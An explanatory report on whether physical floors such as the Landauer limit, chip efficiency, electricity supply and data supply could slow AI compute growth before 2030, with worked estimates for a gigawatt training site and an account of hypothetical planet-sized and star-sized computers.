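# Do physical, energy or data limits slow AI before 2030?

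## The limits in question and what it means for one to bind by 2030

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on large amounts of computation. During training, computers build a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. During inference, they run the finished model for users or for research. Both stages need chips and electricity, and training also needs data. Researchers measure computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication; FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Growth at that pace has to end eventually. Whether it ends or slows markedly by about 2030 depends on four kinds of limits: the laws of physics, chip engineering, electricity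 supply and data supply.

The physical limits apply to computers made of any material. The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can contain.

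Chip engineering runs into problems much sooner. Today's chips use CMOS, a transistor technology that dissipates its switching energy as heat. Their efficiency is the number of operations they perform per joule (FLOP per joule), and it depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that halving arithmetic precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Chip supply also depends on a few manufacturers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge chips, and three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the same package.

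Electricity is not scarce overall, but a developer may be unable to get a very large new supply at one site by a certain month. Data centres of all sorts use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but their demand is concentrated in a few places. The supply usually comes through a grid connection. An operator can avoid the wait for one through on-site (behind-the-meter) generation, which means building power plants at the data centre. It can also offer demand response, an agreement to use less power in the few hours when the grid is short.

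Training text is split into tokens, which are word fragments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and which extrapolates current trends, reports that datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year. It predicts that high-quality human-written text will become scarce, and points to images, other media and machine-generated ("synthetic") data as ways to make up the difference.

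Five views of these limits compete:

- The physical floors lie so far below the energy use of present machines that they have no bearing on this decade.
- CMOS chips have little efficiency left to gain, after which more computation will need proportionally more power.
- Electricity will bind before 2030, or does so already: Linglan Wang, an analyst at the research company Gartner (2026), holds that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability".
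- Electricity will cost some time and no more, because power is cheap beside chips and operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, as Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues.
- Data will run short, because people write new text far more slowly than developers enlarge their training runs.

This list leaves out money, although it could run out before any of the physical inputs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. The extrapolation to 2030 names a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend could break, alongside tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

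### Floors, bottlenecks and delays

A limit binds if relaxing it would make AI capability grow faster. A distant limit does not bind, and neither does a nearby one while some other input is scarcer. Epoch AI judges, for example, that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. More memory would have raised the number of finished AI chips that winter, while more lithography machines would have done little. Once memory makers catch up, the next scarcest input will become the constraint. A company's complaint that it cannot get enough power or memory is therefore good evidence about that quarter but rather weak evidence about 2030.

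Much of the disagreement comes from confusing floors, bottlenecks and delays. A floor is a limit that nobody can cross at any price, such as the Landauer limit on erasing bits, and it can exist for decades without affecting anybody's plans. A bottleneck sets the present rate of growth, as memory did for chips. A delay moves a date once, as when a data centre opens nine months late because it had to wait for its grid connection, and growth then continues at the old pace.

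A one-time delay sets AI developers back by a fixed amount of time, while a bottleneck that slows compute growth sets them further back each year. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. After a single six-month delay, developers would have less than half the compute they would otherwise have had on any later date, but they would reach each milestone only six months late, whether in 2027 or 2030. If a bottleneck instead cut annual growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold, compute would have risen 39-fold after four years rather than 625-fold. Developers would then be about 1.7 years behind the original schedule and would fall roughly five months further behind each year.

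The lag in capability may well be shorter than these lags in compute, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation.

### From power to computation

A simple identity connects the electricity that a site can draw to the size of the model that its owner can train:

training FLOP = power × FLOP per joule × utilisation × duration

Power times duration gives the energy the run consumes. Multiplying that energy by FLOP per joule gives the most operations it could support. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that the run achieves.

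The first factor, IT power, is easy to confuse with facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, while facility power is the larger total that includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak ratio of facility power to IT power of about 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The site in the example below draws 1 GW in all, which at a ratio of 1.2 leaves about 833 MW of IT power. That is about a fifth less than the 1,037 MW or so at the largest AI site in operation.

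The chip figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Analysts express the capacity of other hardware in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and draws 2,090 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The other figures are calculated from these, except the utilisation of 40%, which is an assumption.

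| Quantity | Value | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | chosen for the example |
| IT power | 833 MW | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 |
| GB200 chips | about 399,000 | 833 MW ÷ 2,090 W |
| Efficiency | 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule of IT energy | 2.53 × 1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 2,090 |
| Peak rate | 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 833 MW × 2.4 × 10^12 |
| Utilisation | 40% | assumption |
| Duration | 8.64 million seconds | 100 days |
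| Training compute | about 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP | peak rate × utilisation × duration |

With an overhead of 1.4, the result falls to 5.9 × 10^27, and with a utilisation of 30% and the original overhead, it falls to 5.2 × 10^27. Training in 16-bit numbers would roughly halve the result. H100-equivalents are also based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ from these. The result is therefore accurate to within about a factor of two, which is enough for most of the arguments about 2030.

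It is also about 70 times the roughly 10^26 operations that Ostrovsky gives for recent frontier training. The two figures are compatible because operators divide their sites among many workloads, and the final training run takes less than a quarter of research and development compute at the companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. The rest goes to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. To use a full gigawatt of capacity for one training run, its owner would therefore have to stop all other work on it for three months.

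### The starting position in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of electricity, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other losses. The result is capacity, the power drawn if every chip ran at full power at once, and actual consumption is lower.

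Extrapolation suggests a reasonable range of 40 to 60 GW for the power demand of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2026. Ostrovsky says their power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and another doubling would bring the total to about 60 GW. Gartner puts the power demand of all data centres at 132 GW in 2026 and their consumption at 565 terawatt hours. AI servers use 31% of that electricity, conventional servers 195 terawatt hours and cooling another 195, according to *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* in Tom's Hardware. Applying these shares to the 132 GW gives 41 GW for AI servers alone, or 62 GW with a proportional share of cooling. The 60 and 62 GW estimates agree partly by luck, since the methods differ.

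Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which assembled data on more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading systems grew more slowly, doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Chip efficiency improves by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, excluding the server, and found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because a 2.7-year doubling time implies growth of only 29% a year. Over four years, efficiency would grow 3.8-fold at 40% a year and 2.8-fold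 at 29%, so the discrepancy matters for any 2030 forecast that uses the higher rate.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power required for frontier training has doubled every year. In the identity, doubled power and a 40% gain in efficiency multiply to 2.8, so fivefold annual growth requires a further factor of about 1.8. This remainder is approximate because the rates cover somewhat different periods. It must come from longer runs, better utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the 40% does not capture. All three have limits. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, there is little room below 4-bit numbers, and a 100-day run that grew 1.8 times longer each year would last more than a year by the third year. To sustain fivefold growth up to 2030, developers will have to get more and more of it from power and chips.

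Frontier training runs will also need a growing share of the world's hardware. When Epoch AI made its extrapolation, a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI capacity, which Epoch projected would grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow four- to fivefold a year, one run would need all of that capacity after about five to seven years. Capacity has recently grown faster than projected, tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Faster growth in capacity delays the point at which one run would need all of it, but also requires a matching increase in power.

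### Why 2030, and how long a delay has to be

Power plants, chip factories and major laws commonly take three to ten years from decision to effect. Most of what a government or company starts in late 2026 will begin to have an effect around 2030, and most of what will exist before then is already under way. Data centres are quicker. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a gigawatt site, though securing the site and its grid connection can add to that. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that if Europe decided in 2026 to host a larger share of AI computing, most of the additional capacity would come online in 2030 or 2031. A later horizon would give policy more time to take effect, but trends that grow fivefold each year are a poor guide much beyond 2030.

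Within that horizon, a delay matters for policy if it pushes back the arrival of a capability tier by about a year or more. A capability tier is a level of model ability, offered through the cloud, that triggers duties or access limits under a law or a developer's safety framework. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which the 1 GW site above would pass in three and a half hours. The developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) defines its tiers by what a model can do. A model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity, for instance, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

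The one-year threshold is a judgement, and nine months or eighteen could also be defended. A year's delay is long enough for a regulator to finish a rule or a developer to finish a safeguard before the models in question go on sale, while a delay of a few months is hard to distinguish from ordinary error in forecasts of AI progress. By this standard, a nine-month wait for a grid connection does not matter much, even at the world's largest site. A bottleneck that held the growth of training compute to 2.5-fold a year would put compute a full year behind after about 2.3 years. Whether the capability tiers slipped by as much would depend on how much of the loss was offset by better algorithms.

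## The view that fundamental physical limits are too remote to matter

The case for setting fundamental physical limits aside is that they are far off. Tkachenko estimates in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that digital computers use at least ten million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. Chip efficiency would improve less than fourfold by 2030 at its recent rate, so the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for the thermodynamic limit to constrain chips by then. The estimate rests on generous assumptions, however, and the gap shrinks to about twelvefold under much harsher ones.

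### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the best-known lower limit on the energy used in computing. His paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* modelled a memory bit as a particle in one of two neighbouring wells, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1. It then considered an operation that leaves the particle in the right-hand well wherever it started. If an operator knows where the particle is, the move need not use any net energy in principle, because the energy spent pushing the particle over the barrier is recovered on the way down. A computer, however, applies the same operation whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring both starting positions to the same end, because the laws of mechanics also work backwards, and the reversed push would have to send a particle from one position to two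 different places. The operation therefore needs friction, which releases heat.

The amount of heat follows from entropy, which is S = k ln W for a system that could be in any of W equally likely states:

1. Before the erasure the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so W is 2 and the entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards the bit is certainly 1, so W is 1 and the entropy is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
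4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 K, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules and kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives 4 × 10^-21 joules for kT ln 2, which is the value of kT alone. The slip hardly affects the paper's results, which it presents as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

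For half a century nobody tested the principle, because the heat is too small to measure directly. Physicists then learned to calculate it from the recorded path of a particle. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reported the first test, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) described it in detail. The experimenters held a glass bead two micrometres across in water, using a laser that jumped rapidly between two points. The two points acted as Landauer's wells. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells over one second, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier over another second. They averaged the heat over a few hundred repetitions at each setting. As they made the erasure slower, the average fell towards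 kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

The bead ended in the intended well at most about 95% of the time. An erasure that succeeds with probability p has a lower floor of kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At 95% this is 0.49 kT, or 71% of the floor for a perfect erasure. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, attributes the incomplete erasure to the experimenters' limited control over the shape of the wells. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a different apparatus, which tracks the particle and applies electrical forces to imitate wells of any chosen shape. Another review, *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), reports that the principle has been confirmed at the level of a single atom.

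Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 applies to the average heat released per erased bit. Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008), in *Memory erasure in small systems*, calculated that random fluctuations sometimes allow full erasure with less. These fluctuations average out over a training run of more than 10^25 operations, so they don't save the developer any energy.

### How far above the floor chips run

Comparing a chip with the floor requires an assumption about how many bits each floating-point operation erases. Tkachenko's naive estimate corresponds to one erasure for each bit of a 16-bit number, or about 5 × 10^-20 joules per operation. He puts the actual consumption of recent Nvidia chips at about 5 × 10^-13 joules, ten million times as much. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so each takes 7.1 × 10^-13 joules, about 16 million times the naive estimate.

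By the same convention, each 8-bit operation in the earlier example of a 100-day training run on a 1 GW site would erase 8 bits, and the whole run would need at least 44 kilowatt hours. The computing equipment would actually use 2 billion kilowatt hours.

However, no law requires a 16-bit operation to erase exactly 16 bits. The minimum heat released depends on how many inputs lead to the same output. One of Landauer's examples is a small device that reads and rewrites three bits in each cycle. Its eight starting states lead to only four final ones, and the least heat it can release is 1.18 kT, less than the 2.08 kT for erasing three random bits. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, suggests that arithmetic on N-bit numbers loses between N bits in an ideal design and N log N bits in a more realistic one.

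Counts based on a chip's actual circuits are much higher. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. They also divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it completes per clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 per operation. If every transistor erased a bit during each operation, the minimum energy per operation would rise in proportion. The following table is calculated from these counts and the H100's energy use.

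| Assumed erasures in one 16-bit operation | Bits erased | Floor at 300 K | H100's energy use relative to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each bit of the number | 16 | 4.6 × 10^-20 J | 16 million times |
| N log N, with logarithms to base 2 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^-19 J | 3.9 million times |
| One for each transistor in a multiplier | 4,800 | 1.4 × 10^-17 J | 52,000 times |
| One for each transistor on the chip, shared among its operations | 148,000 | 4.2 × 10^-16 J | 1,700 times |

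The last row overstates the number of erasures because only about a tenth of the transistors in a practical device switch in a given cycle, according to Ho and colleagues, and some of the H100's circuits serve other number formats. Still, the gap changes more than 9,000-fold depending on what is counted, which explains much of the disagreement among published ratios.

Published ratios also differ because some compare the Landauer limit with a single transistor switch rather than a whole operation. Takahashi puts the energy of one switch at about 10^-17 joules and calls this roughly 10,000 times the limit, although the division gives about 3,500. An operation involves many switches and also moves data. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^-13 joules) for a 16-bit operation in a modern chip but 600 femtojoules for sending a single bit across the chip. Landauer's principle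 sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so there is no limit to compare that energy with.

Some researchers have expected chips to reach the floor fairly soon. Ball (2012) reported that Eric Lutz, one of the physicists behind the bead experiment, thought they would approach it within a couple of decades. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, gave a range of 15 to 60 years. They assumed that an ordinary processor discards either 64 bits in each computation or one bit for each of its 4.3 billion transistors. The arithmetic behind the 15-year figure is unreliable, because they describe a gap of three orders of magnitude but their printed figures give a gap of about 40-fold. They also assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, whereas Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, starting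 from the H100, it would take 22 years to close the smallest gap in the table and 49 years to close the largest.

### What speed and reliability add

Landauer's figure is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit when there is no time limit. In the bead experiment, lowering and raising the barrier took two seconds, about 20 billion times as long as a transistor takes to switch (roughly 100 picoseconds). A real computer needs more energy than Landauer's figure because it must work much faster and must also protect its bits from thermal noise, which can knock a particle over a low barrier.

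In Landauer's two-well model, if each switch dissipates an energy of 2Δ, a bit can last through at most about cosh(Δ/kT) switching times before noise scrambles it. To last through 10^20 switching times, a bit must therefore dissipate about 93 kT per switch, or 3.9 × 10^-19 joules, which is 135 times kT ln 2. Because the function is nearly exponential, lasting through 10^40 switching times would only double the dissipation. Landauer warned that the formula is specific to this model, but the result falls within the range given by Ho and colleagues, who add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability and arrive at 4 × 10^-20 to 4 × 10^-19 joules per switch.

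Combining this allowance with the largest transistor count brings the floor much closer. If all 148,000 transistors behind each H100 operation switched every time, and each dissipated 4 × 10^-19 joules, one operation would need at least 5.9 × 10^-14 joules, a twelfth of what the chip uses. If efficiency improved by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach that floor by about 2030.

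This is a serious objection to any claim that the minimum energy for reliable computing must always be millions of times below present use. It does not show that a law of physics will stop progress by 2030, because the number of transistors per operation depends on the design. With a tenth of the transistors switching, the factor is already about 120. A well-optimised 4-bit multiplier needs only some 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. Ho and colleagues expect CMOS chips to stop improving at roughly two hundred times the efficiency of 2023 processors, still far above Landauer's limit in energy use, but that limit applies to only one technology.

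Living cells show that fast, fairly reliable information processing can run much closer to the physical minimum for energy use. Bennett (1973) estimated in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* that the machinery that copies and translates genes dissipates about 5 to 50 kT per step, ten orders of magnitude less than the electronic computers of the time. A cell's machinery cannot run an AI model, but it shows that room-temperature noise alone does not force a machine to use nearly as much energy as a present-day chip.

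Tolerating errors can also reduce the energy required. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011) argues that a switch can dissipate less than kT ln 2 if its two states are harder to tell apart. The saving on erasure itself is small unless errors are common. By the formula for imperfect erasure, a 1% failure rate lowers the minimum energy by only about 8%. Neural networks may therefore gain little from such switches, even though they tolerate low-precision arithmetic.

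### Computing without erasing

A computer can in principle go below Landauer's limit if it never discards information. An ordinary AND gate discards information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Landauer called such operations logically irreversible and thought useful computers needed them. A machine could save the extra information, but its memory would fill with intermediate results, and clearing them would release as much heat as discarding the information at each step.

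Bennett found a way around this problem in 1973, by having the machine undo its own work:

1. The machine computes forwards and records each step in a history.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. It runs the computation backwards, which clears the history step by step and restores the original input.

At the end, the memory holds only the input and the answer. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs temporary storage that grows with the length of the job. Bennett showed that the machine can save storage by working in segments and undoing each one before it begins the next. A job of a million steps with a working memory of 100 units would then need about 20,000 units of temporary storage rather than a million, but its running time would double again.

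Such a machine has no minimum energy per step, but it has to run slowly to save energy. In Bennett's model, random thermal motion carries the computation forwards and backwards, and using a small amount of energy ε per step makes it drift forwards. When ε is well below kT, the speed is proportional to ε/kT, so a machine that uses a hundredth of kT per step runs at about a hundredth of its top speed. Bennett (1982) later traced the energy requirement of ordinary computing to the points where two computation paths merge into one. Each merger requires an extra kT ln 2 of energy, because without it the machine would drift back along paths it never took.

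Partly reversible programs can avoid many erasures without all the extra time and storage that fully reversible programs need. Demaine and colleagues count the bits an algorithm erases, just as programmers count its running time and memory. One of their example algorithms uses a form of matrix multiplication to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a network of V points, the partly reversible version erases about V times fewer bits, while its time and memory grow at the same rate as in the ordinary version. If similar reductions apply to the matrix multiplications in neural networks, the true minimum is lower than even 16 erasures per operation.

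Avoiding bit erasure would save little energy on a current chip. Even if every transistor erased a bit in every operation, erasure would account for about 0.06% of the H100's energy use. Circuits built for reversible logic can save more because they also recover the energy used to charge transistors and wires. Engineers at MIT have built processors that work this way.

In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote that most of the initially plausible conjectures about the physical limits of information handling had turned out to be wrong, and he listed his own mistakes among them. For reversible computing, the correction removed a supposed limit.

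### The floors for neural networks

Counting erasures per operation assumes a digital computer. Tkachenko asks what thermodynamics requires of a neural network built as an analog device, in which physical quantities such as light or voltage represent numbers. Most of a network's computation is weighted sums, which such a device can in principle perform without losing energy, for example by scattering light through a suitable material. The artificial neurons then either pass a signal on or block it.

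In what Tkachenko calls a dynamic device, each neuron switches on or off and has to reset after every pass, which erases a bit. If a network has ν neurons and each switches on with probability p, the least energy per pass is −kTν [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. This equals kT ln 2 per neuron when p is one half, and less when few neurons are active. Because a network has far fewer neurons than operations, this minimum is far lower than one based on the number of operations. In a quasi-static device, which follows its inputs so slowly that it always stays near equilibrium, inference has no minimum energy.

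For Llama 65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters, Tkachenko gives a current energy use of 4 joules per token. He puts the digital floor at 5 × 10^-8 joules and the dynamic analog floor at 10^-14 joules. The digital floor does not quite match his own estimate of 5 × 10^-20 joules per operation. At two operations per parameter, that estimate gives about 6.5 × 10^-9 joules per token, nearly eight times less, which widens the gap between current use and the digital floor.

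Training does have an energy floor even in a quasi-static device. As the device adjusts its parameters, they are disturbed by thermal noise and by random variation between training examples. The device learns properly only while the thermal noise is smaller than this variation, which requires at least about 2NDkT of energy, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. Digital training needs about 6ND operations, which at 16 erasures each comes to about 67NDkT. Analog hardware would therefore lower the floor for training only about 33-fold. The advantage could disappear for models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time, because the digital floor counts only the active parameters. For the training run on the 1 GW site, the analog floor would be about 2.6 kilowatt hours if all the parameters were active.

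These figures again assume unlimited time. Chen, Leugering and colleagues (2024) regard such bounds as impractical for that reason, and in *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* they estimate the energy for training at a finite speed. Their hypothetical hardware stores each parameter behind an energy barrier that starts low, so that early changes take little energy, and rises as the model settles. For a model with 10^15 parameters, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, and a training run of 10^28 operations, they estimate 10^8 to 10^9 joules, against 10^16 joules or more for present methods. Sixteen erasures per operation would give 4.6 × 10^8 joules, within the same range. Training in a finite time could therefore still use far less energy than present methods do, although nobody has built such hardware on anything like this scale.

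Cooling the computer does not help much either. The floor is proportional to temperature, but a refrigerator has to do work to remove the heat, and Tkachenko shows that this work at least cancels the saving.

### The dispute over the proof

Some philosophers and physicists doubt that Landauer's principle has a sound proof. Much of the dispute concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so appears to break the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer is that the demon has to erase its memory of each molecule, and the heat released by erasure offsets what it gained. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, considers John Earman and John Norton's objection the strongest. They argue that if the demon already obeys the second law, we need no further principle to explain why it fails,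 and if it does not, no principle about information can stop it. Bennett largely concedes this, describing Landauer's principle as in a sense a restatement of the second law, useful mainly because it shows where the heat must be released.

Earman and Norton also describe a demon that seems to avoid erasure. It follows one set of instructions if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each set returns the demon's memory to its starting state without erasing an unknown bit. Bennett replies that both sets lead back to the same first instruction, where two possible histories merge into one, and that this loses a bit as an explicit erasure does. Bub (2002), in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, also concludes that Earman and Norton are mistaken and that destroying information unavoidably produces entropy, while acquiring it need not.

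Critics also dispute the entropy calculation. A memory bit with an unknown value still sits in one well, but the general proofs treat it as though it could move between both. Critics argue that the entropy arises when the barrier falls and the particle spreads into a larger space, and that nobody has shown that every possible device must go through this step. Defenders reply that they take the second law as given and derive the principle from it. That seems a reasonable basis for an engineering limit, though it leaves the philosophical question open.

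These criticisms make little difference to the forecast to 2030. If an unknown device could erase a bit while dissipating less than kT ln 2, the floor would be lower than the table shows. Other critics hold that every operation, reversible or not, dissipates at least kT ln 2. Bennett answers them with detailed models of machines that avoid this dissipation, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* cites an experiment in which electric charge moved through a resistor while dissipating much less than that. If those critics were right, reversible computing could not get below the floor, but the floor for ordinary chips would stay the same.

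### Limits on memory and speed

For a region of radius R and total energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, the Bekenstein bound on the information I, in bits, is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Jacob Bekenstein derived it in 1981 from the thermodynamics of black holes. A black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. When an object falls in, its own entropy disappears from view, so the horizon must grow enough to make up for the loss, or total entropy would fall. The smallest possible growth in area is 8πGER/c^4, where G is the gravitational constant. Multiplying by the entropy per unit of area, kc^3/(4Għ), gives 2πkRE/(ħc). The object cannot have held more entropy than this, and dividing by k ln 2 converts the result into bits.

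One kilogram of matter has an energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so within a radius of 10 cm it could hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. An AI accelerator has about 10^12 bits of memory. If memory doubled every two years, it would take about two centuries to reach the bound. Other difficulties would arise long before then, because a kilogram of silicon has about 2 × 10^25 atoms, and a memory with one bit per atom would still be 17 orders of magnitude below the bound. The bound is useful mainly for reasoning about computers the size of planets or stars.

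Quantum mechanics also limits speed. Hans Bremermann argued in 1962 that a computer of mass m can process at most mc^2/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant, because faster changes between distinguishable states need more energy. For one kilogram this is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gave a more rigorous version in 1998. A system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, so it can make at most 4E/h such changes per second. For one kilogram, with all its mass counted as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50 changes per second. If every transistor on an H100 switched in every clock cycle, the chip would make about 1.5 × 10^20 changes per second.

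A comparison for a single transistor is more informative, since no chip can use its whole mass as energy. Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a bit needs at least 1.7 × 10^-24 joules to switch in 100 picoseconds. This is about 1,700 times less than kT ln 2, and the bit must have this energy but need not release it as heat. The two limits are equal at a switching time of about 58 femtoseconds, which corresponds to a clock rate about 9,500 times that of the H100.

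## Where the fundamental limits do bind: planet-sized and star-sized computers

A small literature covers what a civilisation could compute if it had solved every engineering problem and were limited only by the laws of physics. In the designs it describes, those laws determine how large, fast and hot the machine can be. Getting rid of heat is usually the hardest part.

### A computer of one kilogram

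The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considers a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that devotes all its mass-energy to logic. The Margolus–Levitin limit caps its speed at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This total doesn't depend on the design, because dividing the energy among twice as many logic gates makes each gate half as fast.

Lloyd estimates the memory by treating the litre as a box of hot radiation and calculating its entropy, which comes to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This is eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for a kilogram within a radius of 10 cm. The contents would be at about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares them to a thermonuclear explosion.

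Even if all its logic were reversible, the computer would make errors, and correcting an error erases information. The erroneous bits have to leave through the surface as radiation. Lloyd calculates that the machine overheats if more than about one operation in 10^10 goes wrong. At that error rate it needs 4.0 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits, so he concludes that any real machine would have to run more slowly.

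Lloyd also considers a computer made from a kilogram of ordinary matter, which has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second, about 25 orders of magnitude more than an H100. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives tighter bounds for the one-litre machine, three orders of magnitude below Lloyd's for parallel computation and nine below for serial computation.

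### Planet-sized computers

A larger computer has more room for processors but relatively less surface for cooling. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, works out the consequences for "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet. A solid sphere of radius R that produces P watts of heat per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface settles at a temperature T where

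R = 3σT^4 / P

and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K^4. At 1,000 K the largest possible radius is 170 km divided by P. One of Sandberg's examples is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km, close to the 9,760 km at which he estimates that gravity would crush diamond. Without separate radiators it could produce only about 0.02 watts per cubic metre. A human brain produces about 14,000.

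Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, shows why such a machine should run slowly. In reversible logic, the energy used per operation is proportional to speed, so the heat output is proportional to the square of the speed. A sphere built from one proposed type of circuit could have a radius of at most 470 metres at full speed, even at 3,600 K, where molecular matter melts. At 3% of full speed, the radius could be 470 km. The larger sphere would have a billion times the volume, so it would perform about 30 million times as many operations per second.

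Distance also limits how fast a planet-sized computer could run. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a sphere with a radius of 6,000 km, so the parts of a computer that size could work in step no more than 25 times a second. According to the post, a planet-sized computer would have to use reversible logic or consist mostly of storage.

### Using the whole output of a star

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The following table gives calculated figures for a shell that uses all of this power to erase bits at the Landauer limit and radiates the heat from its outer surface.

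| | Shell at 300 K | Shell at 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per erased bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 2.9 × 10^-22 J |
| Bits erased per second | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.3 × 10^48 |
| Heat radiated per square metre | 459 W | 0.046 W |
| Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | 1.7 | 172 |
| Time for light to cross the shell | 29 minutes | 2 days |

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy per erasure, which is proportional to temperature, and reduces errors. The chance that thermal noise knocks a bit over a barrier of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of 10^-19 joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is 3 × 10^-11 at 300 K and 10^-105 at 30 K.

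However, radiated heat falls with the fourth power of temperature. Cutting the temperature tenfold therefore allows ten times as many erasures but needs 10,000 times the area. Jupiter's entire mass, spread over the shell at 30 K, would provide only about 230 grams per square metre.

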